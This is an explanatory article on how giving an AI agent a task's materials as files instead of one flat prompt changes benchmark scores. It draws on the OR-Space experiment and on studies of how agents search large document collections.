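# File System or Flat Prompt: How an Agent's Interface Changes What a Benchmark Measures

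## Agents, benchmarks and the two ways of supplying a task's files

In artificial intelligence research, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Many recent benchmarks set tasks that come with materials, such as a written request, tables of data or a half-finished program. The benchmark's designer can leave these materials as files in a directory and give the language model tools for exploring it, or paste the contents of every file into a single long message. The same model can score differently on the same tasks under these two arrangements, which makes it harder to say what either score means.

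### Models, harnesses and tool calls

A large language model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text. It cannot open a file or run a program on its own, but it becomes an agent when software around it lets it do such things. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop".

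Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes that loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The surrounding software, or harness, sends the model a prompt. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request for an action such as listing the files in a directory. If the reply is a tool call, the harness carries out the action, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. As Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam (2026) explain in *From model to agent*, the model only proposes the tool call, and the platform runs it.

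So even an agent with a whole directory works from a prompt, because whatever it learns about a file reaches it as text that the harness has added. If the materials are pasted into the prompt, the benchmark's designer chooses all of that text before the model starts, whereas if they are supplied as files, the model's own requests determine what is added as it works. The model never sees the contents of a file it doesn't open. An agent's interface is the form in which it receives a task's materials, plus the actions it may take on them.

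A benchmark score, then, belongs to a model and a harness jointly. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes this explicit: to evaluate "an agent" is to evaluate the two working together. (Anthropic has separate names for the software that turns a model into an agent and the software that sets the tasks and grades the results. "Harness" commonly covers both.)

### Why files

Piskala (2026), in *From "Everything is a File" to "Files Are All You Need"*, traces the preference for files back to Unix, the operating system that Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie built at Bell Labs in the early 1970s. Programmers had been learning separate commands for disks and terminals, and Unix made both respond to the same few operations. Builders of agents face a similar problem with databases, web services and documents. A directory lets an agent handle much of this material by listing, reading, writing,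 searching and executing. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor already work largely this way. *Everything is Context* (2025) extends the scheme so that an agent's data, its tools and the notes people leave for it all appear as files.

A task's files may also be too large to fit in a prompt. Every model has a context window, which limits how many tokens (words or fragments of words) it can handle in one call, including both input and output. An office's documents can exceed that limit many times over. Xu and colleagues call packing all the input into the prompt an "anti-pattern", because a crowded prompt costs more and is harder for the model to navigate. They prefer to describe a table's columns and let the model fetch the rows it needs. Anthropic's *Building agents with the Claude Agent SDK* gives the example of a long log file, from which an agent can use standard search commands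 to load only the relevant lines. File names, folder names and timestamps also help the agent judge what to open. Anthropic concedes that exploring is slower than having the material ready, and that a badly guided agent can waste its context window on fruitless searches.

This engineering advice comes from firms that sell agents, and it is mostly about large inputs. The main argument for files doesn't apply to a benchmark task that fits easily into a prompt. The firms also don't treat the matter as settled. Cursor's *Dynamic context discovery* calls files a "simple and powerful primitive" but leaves open whether they will be the final interface.

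### One task, two interfaces

Take an invented example. A bakery wants to know the most profit it can make in a day, and the task consists of four files:

```
docs/request.md
    We bake bread and cakes in one oven, one batch at a time.
    What is the most profit we can make in a day?
    Complete src/plan.py so that it prints the figure in euros.
```

data/products.csv
    product,profit_eur,oven_min,max_batches
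    bread,30,40,8
    cake,50,60,6

data/limits.csv
    resource,hours_per_day
    oven,8

src/plan.py
    (empty)
```

A CSV file is a table in plain text, with commas between the columns. The oven runs for 8 hours, or 480 minutes. Six batches of cake take 360 minutes and earn 300 euros, and three batches of bread take the remaining 120 minutes and earn 90 euros, so the right answer is 390. One table gives time in minutes and the other in hours. A program that treats the 8 as minutes can't fit even one batch, so it prints 0 without crashing.

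A directory like this, holding everything that belongs to one task, is a workspace. The layout copies that of OR-Space, a benchmark for operations research, the branch of mathematics that deals with planning under limits. *OR-Space* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a workspace as five things: documents, parameter files, code, the environment in which the code runs, and the metric that scores the result. The agent has no access to the metric, which in the bakery's case would be a small checking program, or grader, that contains the number 390.

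Under the file-system interface, a successful attempt might go like this:

1. The prompt contains a short instruction to complete the task in the directory, and descriptions of the available tools. It mentions neither bread nor ovens.
2. The model asks for a listing of the directory. The harness returns the four paths.
3. The model asks to read `docs/request.md`, and now has the goal and the name of the script.
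4. It reads the two CSV files. The headings `oven_min` and `hours_per_day` give away the mismatch in units, provided the model takes notice of them.
5. It writes a program into `src/plan.py` which opens the two tables and computes the best plan.
6. It runs the program. Suppose the program looks for `products.csv` and omits the folder name. Python stops with an error, the harness passes the error message back, and the model corrects the path and runs the program again. This time it prints 390.
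7. The model submits, and the grader checks the result.

An agent may skip any of these steps. It may never open `limits.csv`, or it may submit without running anything. Harnesses also differ in the tools they offer. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built from transport and city data that gives agents five tools: read a file, write a file, edit a string in a file, run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), and submit.

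Now the same task as a full flat prompt. The first and only message contains the instruction, the directory tree and the complete text of all four files, each under its path. There are no tools. The model has to notice the units, work out the plan and write the program, all in one reply. The harness saves the program and runs it once for the grader. If the program omits the folder name here, the attempt fails, because the error message never gets back to the model. (Then again, the model has the numbers in front of it and could write them straight into the program, opening no files at all, unless the task forbids that.)

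The flat prompt thus removes the work of searching through files and the chance to try things out. How much searching the agent would otherwise do depends on the workspace. The bakery has four files, and the task needs all of them. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) complain in *Workspace-Bench 1.0* that many benchmarks with files are similar, because their designers supply a ready-made package for each task, which spares the agent the searching and filtering that office work demands. Their own workspaces contain 20,476 files in total.

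### Prompts that leave things out

Studies that compare agents with plain prompting do not all use the same plain prompt, and the differences matter a great deal.

A task-only prompt contains the instructions and none of the data. For the bakery, the model would get the request and have to write the program without seeing the tables. The program can still read the real tables when it runs, because they are in its directory. But the model has to guess that a column is called `oven_min` rather than `baking_time`, and it has no way to determine that the oven's limit is in hours.

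A schema-summary prompt adds a short description of the input files. García-Carrasco and colleagues generate this description automatically. For each CSV file, it gives the number of rows and columns, the column names with their apparent types (such as text or whole number) and the first three rows. The whole summary is limited to 6,000 characters. The bakery's tables are so short that such a summary would reproduce them entirely. For a table of several thousand rows, it would show the layout but almost none of the data.

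With a full flat prompt as the comparison, both sides have access to the same information, but the file-system side has to do extra work to get it, so a lower score with files would be unsurprising. Files should help when the comparison is a task-only prompt, because the file-system side can find out things that the other side can only guess. García-Carrasco and colleagues warn that if a model does badly because it wasn't told what the data looked like, comparing its score with that of an agent with tools misattributes the effect of missing information to a lack of interaction. They added the schema-summary condition to separate the two causes.

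### Scores and signs

The usual score is Pass@1, the share of tasks that the agent solves on its first attempt. An attempt covers everything the agent does up to submission, however many tool calls it makes. The bakery agent that forgot a folder name, read the error and fixed its program therefore still counts as succeeding on its first attempt, while the same mistake under a flat prompt counts as a failure.

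Differences between two such percentages are in percentage points. A fall from 70% to 60% is ten points, or about 14 percent in relative terms. OR-Space has 100 tasks of each type, so one task is worth one point. Zhou and colleagues give the standard error of a pass rate *p* as √(*p*(1 − *p*)/100), which is five points when the rate is 50%, so small differences on a test of this size may be noise. When the answer is a piece of writing, a grader may instead award points against a checklist, and differences are then in points on that scale.

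The interface effect is the score with the file system minus the score with a prompt, for the same model and the same tasks:

interface effect = score with files − score with prompt

A negative value means that the file system lowered the score. Zhou and colleagues subtract in this order too. The effect always needs the name of the prompt attached to it, as some made-up scores for a single model show:

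| Condition | File contents in the first prompt | Tools | Pass@1 (invented) | Interface effect against this prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | None | Yes | 60% | – |
| Full flat prompt | All | No | 70% | −10 points |
| Schema-summary prompt | Layout and sample rows | No | 50% | +10 points |
| Task-only prompt | None | No | 30% | +30 points |

One researcher could report from these figures that files lowered the model's score by 10 points, and another that files raised it by 30. Both would be right, and their reports would not conflict. García-Carrasco and colleagues split the figure in the bottom row into two parts. Here, going from the task-only prompt to the summary adds 20 points, and going from the summary to the workspace adds another 10. They describe this split as bookkeeping, meaning that the two parts always add up to the total but are not necessarily independent of each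 other.

### What was being measured?

Suppose the bakery task is one of a hundred similar tasks in a benchmark designed to measure skill at turning business problems into mathematics. That skill is the benchmark's construct, the ability it is meant to measure. The bakery's mathematics and the right answer, 390, are the same under every interface. If the score changes when only the interface changes, the benchmark may be measuring something besides that skill.

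The answer depends partly on whether handling files belongs to the ability in question, and partly on the fact that changing "only the interface" changes several things at once. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026) describes a stricter comparison, in which agents have the same executable actions through either the command line or MCP (a standard protocol for connecting models to outside tools), and the difference is in how the harness presents those actions and reports their results. Replacing a flat prompt with files changes more than that. The agent with files must find them, learn their structure and write code that opens them from the right place, and any of these steps can make it fail a task. It can also run and correct its code, and it doesn't have to read through a long prompt, either of which can help it complete tasks. An interface effect near zero might therefore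 mean that the interface hardly matters for those tasks, or that two large effects cancelled out.

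## The OR-Space experiment: the same tasks with files and with a flat prompt

Zhou and colleagues measured the interface effect directly in OR-Space, which they released in May 2026. In their main experiment, they ran 20 models on the benchmark with files. They then gave six of those models the same tasks as full flat prompts. On the two kinds of task that require code, the six models scored about 8 and 12 points higher on average with flat prompts. On the third kind, which requires written answers, the interface made almost no difference.

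### Turning word problems into workspaces

The tasks come from IndustryOR, an older benchmark of 100 optimization problems, each described in a single text. According to *Beyond Verified Answers* (2026), a paper on training models for operations research, the problems cover 13 industries, five problem categories and three levels of difficulty.

Zhou and colleagues used a language model to split each text into a workspace. They told it to restate the problem as a business document, put the numbers into CSV files and write a program that computes the answer from those files. They accepted a draft only if the program reproduced the known answer to within 0.1 percent, and researchers with experience in the field reviewed the tasks. The business document was still supposed to quote every number, so an agent that has read it may already know all the values. But the rules require the agent's script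 to load them from the tables, which requires the exact names of files, columns and entries.

IndustryOR itself is not very reliable. *OptiMind* (2025) reports that optimization experts found errors in 50% of the original test problems. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (2025) reports an error rate of 54% from a similar check by 11 experts. The survey traces such errors to illogical problem descriptions, poorly defined parameters and wrong reference answers. *Beyond Verified Answers* uses a corrected release, but Zhou and colleagues don't state which release they started from.

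This matters more for the absolute scores than for the interface effect, since both interfaces use the same tasks and reference answers. If a wrong reference answer makes a task impossible to pass, the task counts as a failure with both interfaces and adds nothing to the difference between them. Such tasks can shrink an interface effect but seem unlikely to produce one.

### Build, Revise and Explain

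In a Build task, the agent gets the business document, the tables and an empty folder for code. It must write an optimization model, which states precisely what to decide, which limits apply and what to maximize or minimize. For the bakery, the decisions are how many batches of bread and cake to make, the limits are the 480 minutes of oven time and the maximum batches of each, and the goal is the highest profit. The agent writes the model as a Python script, and the harness passes it to a solver, a program that searches for the best decision. The default is Gurobi, a commercial solver.

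In a Revise task, the business has changed its rules. The agent gets the original workspace, including a working program for the old rules, plus the revised requirements and data, and writes a script for the new situation. Suppose the bakery now has to spend half an hour cleaning the oven on any day when it bakes cake. The script then needs a yes-or-no decision that the old program didn't have, and the best profit falls from 390 to 360 euros. Zhou and colleagues wanted changes of roughly this kind, which alter the problem's structure as well as its numbers. They had the revised documents rewritten without phrases such as "add a constraint", so that the agent would have to work out the mathematical change from a description of how the business operates. As a check, they had another model call solve each revised problem from the documents and data alone, and they rejected the problem if the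 result differed from the reference answer by more than 0.1 percent.

Revise has several versions, which differ in what the agent sees of the old solution. The interface comparison uses Revise-code, in which the agent sees the old program but not the formal mathematics behind it.

The scoring rule is the same for Build and Revise. The script must run without an error, within a limit of 120 seconds, and the solver must report that it has found an optimal solution. The value of that solution, *v*, must also be close to the reference value, *v*\*:

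|*v* − *v*\*| / max(1, |*v*\*|) ≤ 0.01

The "max" prevents the formula from dividing by a number close to zero. For the original bakery task, any value from 386.1 to 393.9 would pass. There is no partial credit, so a misspelled column name fails a script even if its mathematics is correct. A script with the wrong mathematics can also pass if its answer happens to fall within one percent of the right one.

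Explain tasks work differently. The agent gets both the original and the revised workspace, along with the solver's records, and answers a question in writing. It might have to explain which limit is holding back profit, or what a revision did to the set of possible plans. The answer gets a mark from 0 to 100:

| Part of the mark | Points |
|---|---|
| Required facts, such as names, units and values | up to 35 |
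| Correct reasoning from those facts | up to 35 |
| Use of evidence from the workspace | up to 20 |
| Clear and direct answer | up to 10 |
| Deduction for invented facts or claims | up to −12 |

A program checks exact items such as variable names and numbers, and a separate language model judges the rest.

### The two conditions and the results

Under the file-system interface, each agent can read and write within its own workspace and has no network access. For the flat variant, Zhou and colleagues put the same workspace into a single prompt in the style of JSON, a text format for structured data. The prompt includes the directory tree and the full text of every Markdown, CSV and Python file. (The Markdown files are the business documents.)

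The OR-Space paper makes this comparison on six models and doesn't explain how they were chosen. They include the best performer on Build, `gemini-3.1-pro`, and a much older model, `gpt-4o`, but none of the small open models at the bottom of the main results. In the table below, Build and Revise-code scores are Pass@1 percentages, and Explain scores are average marks out of 100.

| Model | Build, files | Build, flat | Effect | Revise-code, files | Revise-code, flat | Effect | Explain, files | Explain, flat | Effect |
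|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-3.1-pro | 72 | 72 | 0 | 81 | 94 | −13 | 73.00 | 72.55 | +0.45 |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 67 | 70 | −3 | 71 | 85 | −14 | 68.87 | 68.76 | +0.11 |
| gpt-5.4 | 59 | 66 | −7 | 79 | 89 | −10 | 86.52 | 86.17 | +0.35 |
| claude-sonnet-4.5 | 53 | 62 | −9 | 78 | 85 | −7 | 77.58 | 75.68 | +1.90 |
| qwen3-max | 49 | 60 | −11 | 60 | 75 | −15 | 74.66 | 77.19 | −2.53 |
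| gpt-4o | 25 | 44 | −19 | 36 | 50 | −14 | 59.36 | 57.55 | +1.81 |
| **Average** | **54.2** | **62.3** | **−8.2** | **67.5** | **79.7** | **−12.2** | **73.3** | **73.0** | **+0.3** |

Flattening the workspace raised the models' scores on code. Across the six models, the number of Build tasks solved rose from 325 to 374 out of 600. The number of Revise-code tasks solved rose from 405 to 478, also out of 600, which reduced failures by more than a third.

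The flat prompt no longer tests file skills. Zhou and colleagues keep the file system as their default because they regard handling files as a "substantive" part of the job's difficulty. Someone who only wants to know whether a model can formulate an optimization problem might look at the same table and prefer the flat prompt.

### How firm the differences are

The largest gap in the table is `gpt-4o`'s on Build, where it solved 25 tasks with files and 44 with the flat prompt. With 100 tasks behind each, these two scores have standard errors of 4.3 and 5.0 points. If the scores came from separate samples of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be

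√(4.3² + 5.0²) ≈ 6.6 points.

The 19-point gap is nearly three times its standard error. If the interface made no difference, the probability (*p*) of a gap at least this large in either direction would be about 0.004. But the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about 6 points to about 32.

Both scores come from the same 100 tasks, so the significance of the difference depends on how many tasks changed from failure to success or the reverse. Zhou and colleagues report only the totals, but these set limits on that number. At one extreme, the 25 tasks that `gpt-4o` solved with files are all among the 44 that it solved with the flat prompt. In that case 19 tasks changed, all in favour of the flat prompt, which would almost never happen by chance. At the other extreme, the two sets don't overlap, so 69 tasks changed, 44 in favour of the flat prompt and 25 in favour of files. Even then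 *p* is about 0.03. The first extreme is probably nearer the truth, because a task that is easy under one interface tends to be easy under the other.

So this gap is probably real, but it is the largest of the twelve gaps on code, and picking the largest of many noisy differences tends to exaggerate its size. The other gaps are less clear individually. If we again treat the scores as separate samples, no other model's Build gap reaches twice its standard error. On Revise-code, four of the six gaps do: those of `gemini-3.1-pro`, `deepseek-v4-pro`, `qwen3-max` and, only just, `gpt-4o`.

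The models together provide stronger evidence than most of them do alone. A sign test uses only the direction of each gap, not its size. If the interface didn't matter, each model would be as likely to do better with files as with the flat prompt. On Revise-code, all six did worse with files, and the probability of six results in the same direction is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03. On Build, five did worse and one scored the same. The test leaves out the tie, so the probability is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. On Explain, five did slightly better with files and one did worse, which gives *p* ≈ 0.22 and no real evidence of a difference.

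A sign test assumes that the six models' results are independent, but they aren't fully independent because all six models attempted the same 100 tasks in the same harness. If a quirk of the harness made files awkward to use, it could have lowered all six scores, and the test would count that single cause as six pieces of evidence. The result therefore better predicts how another model would do on OR-Space than how these models would do on a different benchmark.

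Zhou and colleagues also reran the benchmark with three other solvers and report the scores in the appendix of OR-Space. These scores give a rough idea of how much a model's result with files varies for reasons unrelated to flat prompts. Some results vary a lot depending on the solver: `deepseek-v4-pro` solved between 36 and 67 Build tasks, and `gpt-4o` between 21 and 37. A gap of three or even ten points looks less impressive next to this much variation.

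But the penalty for files on Revise-code is hard to attribute to chance. For all six models, the flat-prompt score is higher than the best of the four scores with files: 94 against 83 for `gemini-3.1-pro`, for example, and 50 against 43 for `gpt-4o`. This comparison favors files, since it sets the best of four scores against a single one. In the same comparison on Build, the flat prompt scores higher for four models, ties for `gpt-5.4`, and scores one point lower for `gemini-3.1-pro`. The penalty on Build is therefore likely but less certain. It averages 8.2 points, but would average 6 without `gpt-4o`.

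Repeated runs under both interfaces would have helped separate random variation between runs from lasting differences between tasks. A later benchmark gives some idea of how large that variation can be. *OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran eleven models five times on each of 31 operations-research tasks and recorded whether each solution met all the client's hard requirements. The least consistent model, `GLM-5.3-Flash`, had a reported spread so large that its outcome must have differed between runs on about half of the tasks. `Claude Opus 5` was far steadier. Zhou and colleagues used settings that keep a model's output fairly stable, but they don't report how stable it was.

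### What the design leaves open

Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower scores with files to file discovery, schema inspection and the need to write code with correct file paths. All three are plausible, and the paper's audit of failed attempts includes examples of trouble with file formats and the names of entries. But the experiment can't show how much each contributes, because the flat prompt changes all three at once. OR-Space doesn't include conditions that would separate them, such as telling the agent which files it needs but leaving it to read them, or describing the tables in advance but leaving it to write the code.

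It is also unclear whether only the file-system agents had to write code with correct file paths, because Zhou and colleagues describe the flat prompt's contents but not the rules for the resulting script. If a model with a flat prompt could copy the numbers straight into its script, it avoided file paths altogether. If it had to load the tables too, both sides faced the same requirement, and the difference must come from how well the model knew the paths and column names when it wrote the code.

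A bigger uncertainty is what the agents with files could do. Zhou and colleagues refer to "filesystem tools", but they don't list them or state how many turns an agent had. The prompts they print for the code tasks mention no tools. One, which they describe as the prompt for the headline benchmark, presents the problem and data as already given to the model. Another describes the layout of the workspace, including the path of the main document, and leaves the agent to discover only the names of the CSV files. Both specify a single script as the only output, and the second includes the instruction "Return ONLY raw Python source".

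Taken literally, that would be one reply with no exploration. But the agents must have seen the data somehow, either by opening files themselves or because the harness put some of the contents into the prompt. A script has to use the exact names in the tables, and a model seems unlikely to have guessed them correctly on 72 tasks out of 100. If the agents had not seen the tables, the "file system" condition would be closer to a task-only prompt, and its lower scores would be largely due to missing information.

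The published description also doesn't make clear whether the agents could run their scripts before submitting them. This makes a large difference to what the experiment means, because an agent that can't run anything has all the extra work of dealing with files but no chance to correct a wrong path the way the bakery agent did.

The failures hint that the agents either couldn't test their work or often didn't. In the main experiment, 18.2% of Revise submissions ended in a runtime error. Even `gemini-3.1-pro` submitted a Build script that crashed while loading a table, which a single trial run would have revealed. This evidence is indirect, because weak models account for many of the runtime errors and an agent may see an error but fail to fix it. The public package is supposed to include the models' raw outputs and scoring traces, which should show whether the agents ran any scripts before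 submitting them. Until someone checks, it would be rash to apply the 8- and 12-point penalties to agents known to be able to run code.

Other benchmarks in the field document this better. In *ORAgentBench*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) set 107 tasks with several data files each and name the harness for every model: Codex for OpenAI's models and Claude Code for the rest. Their agents have to write and run code, so execution is clearly part of the test. But Li and colleagues wanted to find out how well agents do this work, how much it costs and why they fail, not to compare interfaces.

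For Explain, it is not clear whether the flat prompt included the solver records. Those records are mostly log and JSON files, and the description of the flat prompt mentions only Markdown, CSV and Python files. If that list is complete, the models with flat prompts had to answer questions about a solution without seeing the solver's output, and the near-zero effect comes from comparing two conditions with different information. But Zhou and colleagues write that the flat variant contains "the same workspace", and in discussing Explain they assume that the models had solver records, so the records were probably included.

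Finally, the six models are no longer among the strongest. By October 2026, Wang and colleagues were testing newer ones, including `GPT-5.6 Sol`, `Claude Opus 5` and `Grok 4.6`, on tasks from paid consulting projects. They ran the models in Claude Code with shell access, and `Grok 4.6` met all the hard requirements in 88% of its attempts. These models can evidently do a good deal of operations research from a client's original files. Wang and colleagues' research questions don't cover whether the models would do still better with everything in one prompt.

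## Finding the right files

Zhou and colleagues offer three explanations for the lower scores with files. The first is file discovery, which means working out which files exist and which ones the task needs. OR-Space is poorly suited to studying this because its workspaces are so small. Other benchmarks have thousands or even millions of files, and in a few experiments researchers have changed how the agent searches while keeping the questions the same.

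### How an agent looks for a file

Suppose the bakery has become a chain, and `limits.csv` is now one of 50,000 files on a company drive. An agent would probably list a few directories and guess from their names which ones matter. It might then search inside the files for a word such as "oven", open the most promising results, judge whether they contain what it needs, and decide whether to keep looking.

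An agent's tools limit which files it can find. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) compares ways of searching large document collections, including an agent with three tools for exploring a company's messages, tickets and documents. The listing tool returns at most 200 names, so it leaves out 800 files in a folder of 1,000. The search tool looks for an exact string and returns at most 30 paths. A search for "oven" would miss a file that only mentions "baking capacity", and if 4,000 files mention ovens, the right one may not be among the 30. The reading tool returns only the first 8,000 characters of a document, so the agent could open the right file and dismiss it because the relevant passage comes later.

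Text search also works only on files that contain text. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a benchmark from the software company Databricks, asks 133 questions about 89,000 pages of US Treasury Bulletins, many of them scans. Databricks removed the hidden text layer from many of the PDF files, so an agent can't search them for a word until it has converted the pages to text. The leading agents averaged 34.1% on this collection. When Databricks supplied a version converted by its own software, scores rose by an average of 16.1% in relative terms. Clean text makes the right page easier to find and its tables easier to read, and the gain combines both effects.

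Even an agent that opens the right document can draw the wrong conclusion from it. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DR-DCI*, describe a system that lets an agent copy batches of documents from a huge collection into a local workspace, which it then searches with ordinary terminal commands. One question was about a book on an addictive substance made from a flower. The agent opened a library record that named two such books by the right author, and it answered with the wrong title. (The question as printed seems to fit both books, so this may not be entirely the agent's fault.)

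Agents also give up too early. In 49 of the system's 830 runs, the agent reported low confidence and said that it lacked evidence or couldn't determine the answer. All 49 answers were wrong. Lu and colleagues then gave the same workspaces to a fresh agent that knew nothing of the earlier attempt, and it answered 17 of the questions correctly. Some of that improvement comes from luck on a second try, but the fresh agent didn't fetch any more documents.

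### Retrieval recall and access recall

Wijaya, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SANA*, use two measures to distinguish files that an agent never finds from files that it finds but doesn't open:

retrieval recall = needed files that the search returned / all needed files

access recall = needed files that the agent opened / all needed files

The bakery agent needs three files: the request and the two tables. If the search returns all three but the agent opens only two, retrieval recall is 100% and access recall is 67%.

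*LAKEQA* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a data lake, a large store of files in many formats with no common layout. The lake holds about 40 million files (9.5 terabytes) from Wikipedia and Data.gov, the US government's open-data site. One task is to find which elementary school near Clinton Hill in Brooklyn had the fewest violent incidents, counting only schools with very small classes. The agent has to look up which neighborhoods border Clinton Hill, find the schools in them, check their class sizes and then compare the incident records. Each search depends on the previous answer, so the agent can't list the files it needs at the start. The annotators also removed clues to file names from the questions. For example, the incident data has "vadir" in its name, but the question refers only to violent incidents in the city's public schools.

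On the full set of 1,007 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a retrieval recall of 42% and an access recall of 13%. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 39% and 6%. On a subset of 135 tasks, Wang and colleagues also recorded how far each run got:

| Furthest stage reached | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search returned no needed file | 31 | 112 | 20 |
| Search returned a needed file, but the agent opened none | 56 | 10 | 19 |
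| Agent downloaded a needed file but never examined it | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Agent examined a needed file but answered wrongly | 20 | 10 | 49 |
| Correct answer | 24 | 3 | 45 |

GPT-5.2's most common failure was not opening needed files that appeared in its search results. It hadn't examined a single needed file in 91 of its 111 failures, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 hadn't in 41 of its 90. These counts probably understate how much trouble the models had finding files, because examining one needed file is enough to put a run in the fourth row, and the tasks in this subset need about 15 documents on average.

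An agent can still answer correctly with low recall. DeepSeek-R1 answered 16% of the full set correctly while opening only 0.4% of the files on the annotators' lists. It presumably remembered some answers, guessed others or found the facts elsewhere. Wijaya and colleagues point out that more than one set of files may be enough to answer the same question.

### What better search is worth

To find out how many failures are due to search, Wijaya and colleagues replaced parts of the agent's equipment with idealized versions on the same 135 LakeQA tasks. The ordinary search tool uses BM25, a standard formula that ranks files by how well their words match the query. The ideal search tool covers only the files the task needs. The agent still has to decide what to look for, and it gets nothing back if its query matches none of those files. In another condition, the agent has no search tool and starts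 with the needed sources in its context, but it still has to analyze the data with code.

They idealized data analysis too. Normally the agent writes and runs its own database queries or Python code. With the ideal tool, it also states what it wants to compute, and the tool returns a verified answer or has a stronger model write the code. In each comparison below, the rest of the equipment is ideal:

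| Change | gpt-5.4-nano | gpt-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 → ideal search | 23.0% → 37.0% (+14.1) | 63.0% → 76.3% (+13.3) |
| BM25 → needed sources supplied | 23.0% → 51.8% (+28.9) | 63.0% → 77.0% (+14.1) |
| Ordinary → ideal data analysis | 28.9% → 37.0% (+8.2) | 57.8% → 76.3% (+18.5) |

With ideal search, the weaker model, gpt-5.4-nano, gained 19 tasks and gpt-5-mini gained 18 (calculated from unrounded scores). If we treat the scores as separate samples, each gain is about two and a half times its standard error, so search very likely matters for both models. It is less clear whether search matters more than analysis. Search helped the weaker model more than analysis did, and analysis helped the stronger model more than search did, but the differences are only eight and seven tasks.

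The models differ more sharply in the middle row. Supplying the sources, instead of making the model query an ideal search tool for them, raised gpt-5.4-nano's score by another 15 points but helped gpt-5-mini complete only one more task. The weaker model evidently had trouble searching for the right things, which a better search engine can't fix.

gpt-5-mini's 13.3-point gain from ideal search overlaps with its gains from ideal analysis and planning, so it isn't discovery's separate share of the score. The three gains add up to 41 points, but using all three ideal versions at once raised the score by only 20. A task that needs both good search and good analysis counts toward both gains.

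Lu and colleagues instead took a search tool away from their agent. It could still fetch documents, see a ranked list of the top 20 and read them one at a time, but it could no longer search across the documents in its workspace. Its correct answers on 100 questions fell from 82 to 40. It also fetched documents about 20 times per question, up from three or four.

People also find searching hard. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) compares agents with humans on questions about document collections. People scored 99.4% when an ideal search tool supplied the right documents and 82.2% when they had to find them with BM25. An agent using Gemini 3 Pro and BM25 also scored 82.2%.

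The details of the search tool can matter a great deal. GPT-5-mini solved 3 of the 135 LakeQA tasks in Wang and colleagues' own experiment and 76 in Wijaya and colleagues' most basic setup. That setup had BM25 search, showed a description and preview of each result, summarized long histories and nudged the agent when it repeated itself. Retrieval recall was 54%, compared with 6% in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Wijaya and colleagues warn that their results are not a direct reproduction. The tasks may also have changed, since Wijaya and colleagues count about 7 needed sources per task instead of 15. Still, it is hard to tell from either score alone how well GPT-5-mini answers questions about data.

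The way search results reach the model can also affect accuracy. *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) compares exact word search with vector search, which looks for passages of similar meaning, on 116 questions. When the results appeared inline in the conversation, word search did better for every combination of model and harness. When the harness delivered them programmatically, vector search did better in five of ten combinations. With word search, the accuracy of GPT-5.4 in Codex fell from 93.1% with inline results to 55.2% with programmatic delivery.

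### More files, same questions

Wijaya and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on a converted version of KramaBench, a data-analysis benchmark. It has 1,764 sources instead of 40 million, and each of its 83 tasks needs only 2.3 of them on average. Ideal search added 2.4 points for gpt-5.4-nano and 6.0 for gpt-5-mini, while ideal analysis added 24.1 and 14.5. This is consistent with discovery mattering less in smaller collections, but the two benchmarks also ask different kinds of questions.

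Lu and colleagues ran a cleaner test by keeping the same 100 questions and evidence and adding only irrelevant web pages. An agent that searched the whole collection with terminal commands answered 67 questions correctly among 100,000 documents, 66 among 200,000, 32 among 400,000, and 29 among 800,000.

Much of that collapse came from tool failures. Searches increasingly ran into a 30-second limit, and the share of tool calls that failed rose from 1.6% to 54.7%. The agent that could fetch batches of documents through a search index avoided this problem. It answered 80 questions correctly among 100,000 documents and 70 among 10 million. The number of files evidently affects the score, but how much depends on the tools for searching them.

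### Flat directories and flat prompts

"Flat" can describe a directory or a prompt. In a flat directory, all the files are in one folder and the agent still has to find and open the ones it needs, whereas a full flat prompt already contains every file's contents, so there is nothing to discover. A whole code repository can sometimes fit into a prompt, but LakeQA's 9.5 terabytes can't, so the nearest equivalent is to supply only the needed files. Choosing those files in advance does part of the agent's work for it.

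Singh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Librarian Agents*, tested what folders contribute. They trained one agent to organize documents into a hierarchy of summary files, with links to the originals, for a second agent that answers questions. They then rearranged the finished workspaces without changing the contents and asked 435 questions about 49 collections of documents. The table gives standard errors after the ± signs:

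| Layout | Accuracy | Tokens used for navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Original folders | 55.9% ± 2.6 | 3,635 ± 216 |
| No folders | 57.7% ± 2.8 | 5,497 ± 356 |
| Contents shuffled among folders | 51.7% ± 2.9 | 3,612 ± 221 |

Removing the folders made no clear difference to accuracy, since the rise of 1.8 points is smaller than either standard error. But it made the agent use about 50% more tokens, far too large a difference to be noise. Part of the increase may come from the setup, because the answering agent starts with the top-level entries in its context, and flattening could increase their number.

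The results for the shuffled layout suggest that misleading folders are worse than none. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The 4.1-point drop is barely larger than its standard error of about 3.9 if we treat the scores as independent samples, although a question-by-question comparison would probably be more precise.

Two other studies also found only modest differences in accuracy. Lu and colleagues' agent answered 82 of 100 questions correctly when all its documents were in one folder and 75 when each batch it fetched had its own folder. The version with separate folders contained more of the needed documents (85% against 80%), yet the agent made 42 tool calls per question instead of 26. These folders grouped documents by when they arrived rather than by topic, so they were unlikely to help much. The seven-question gap is also small, given that another single-folder version, with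 smaller batches, scored 78. In *AGORA* (2026), a benchmark about workplace documents, DeepSeek-V4-Pro instead scored higher with folders (40.4%) than without (37.5%).

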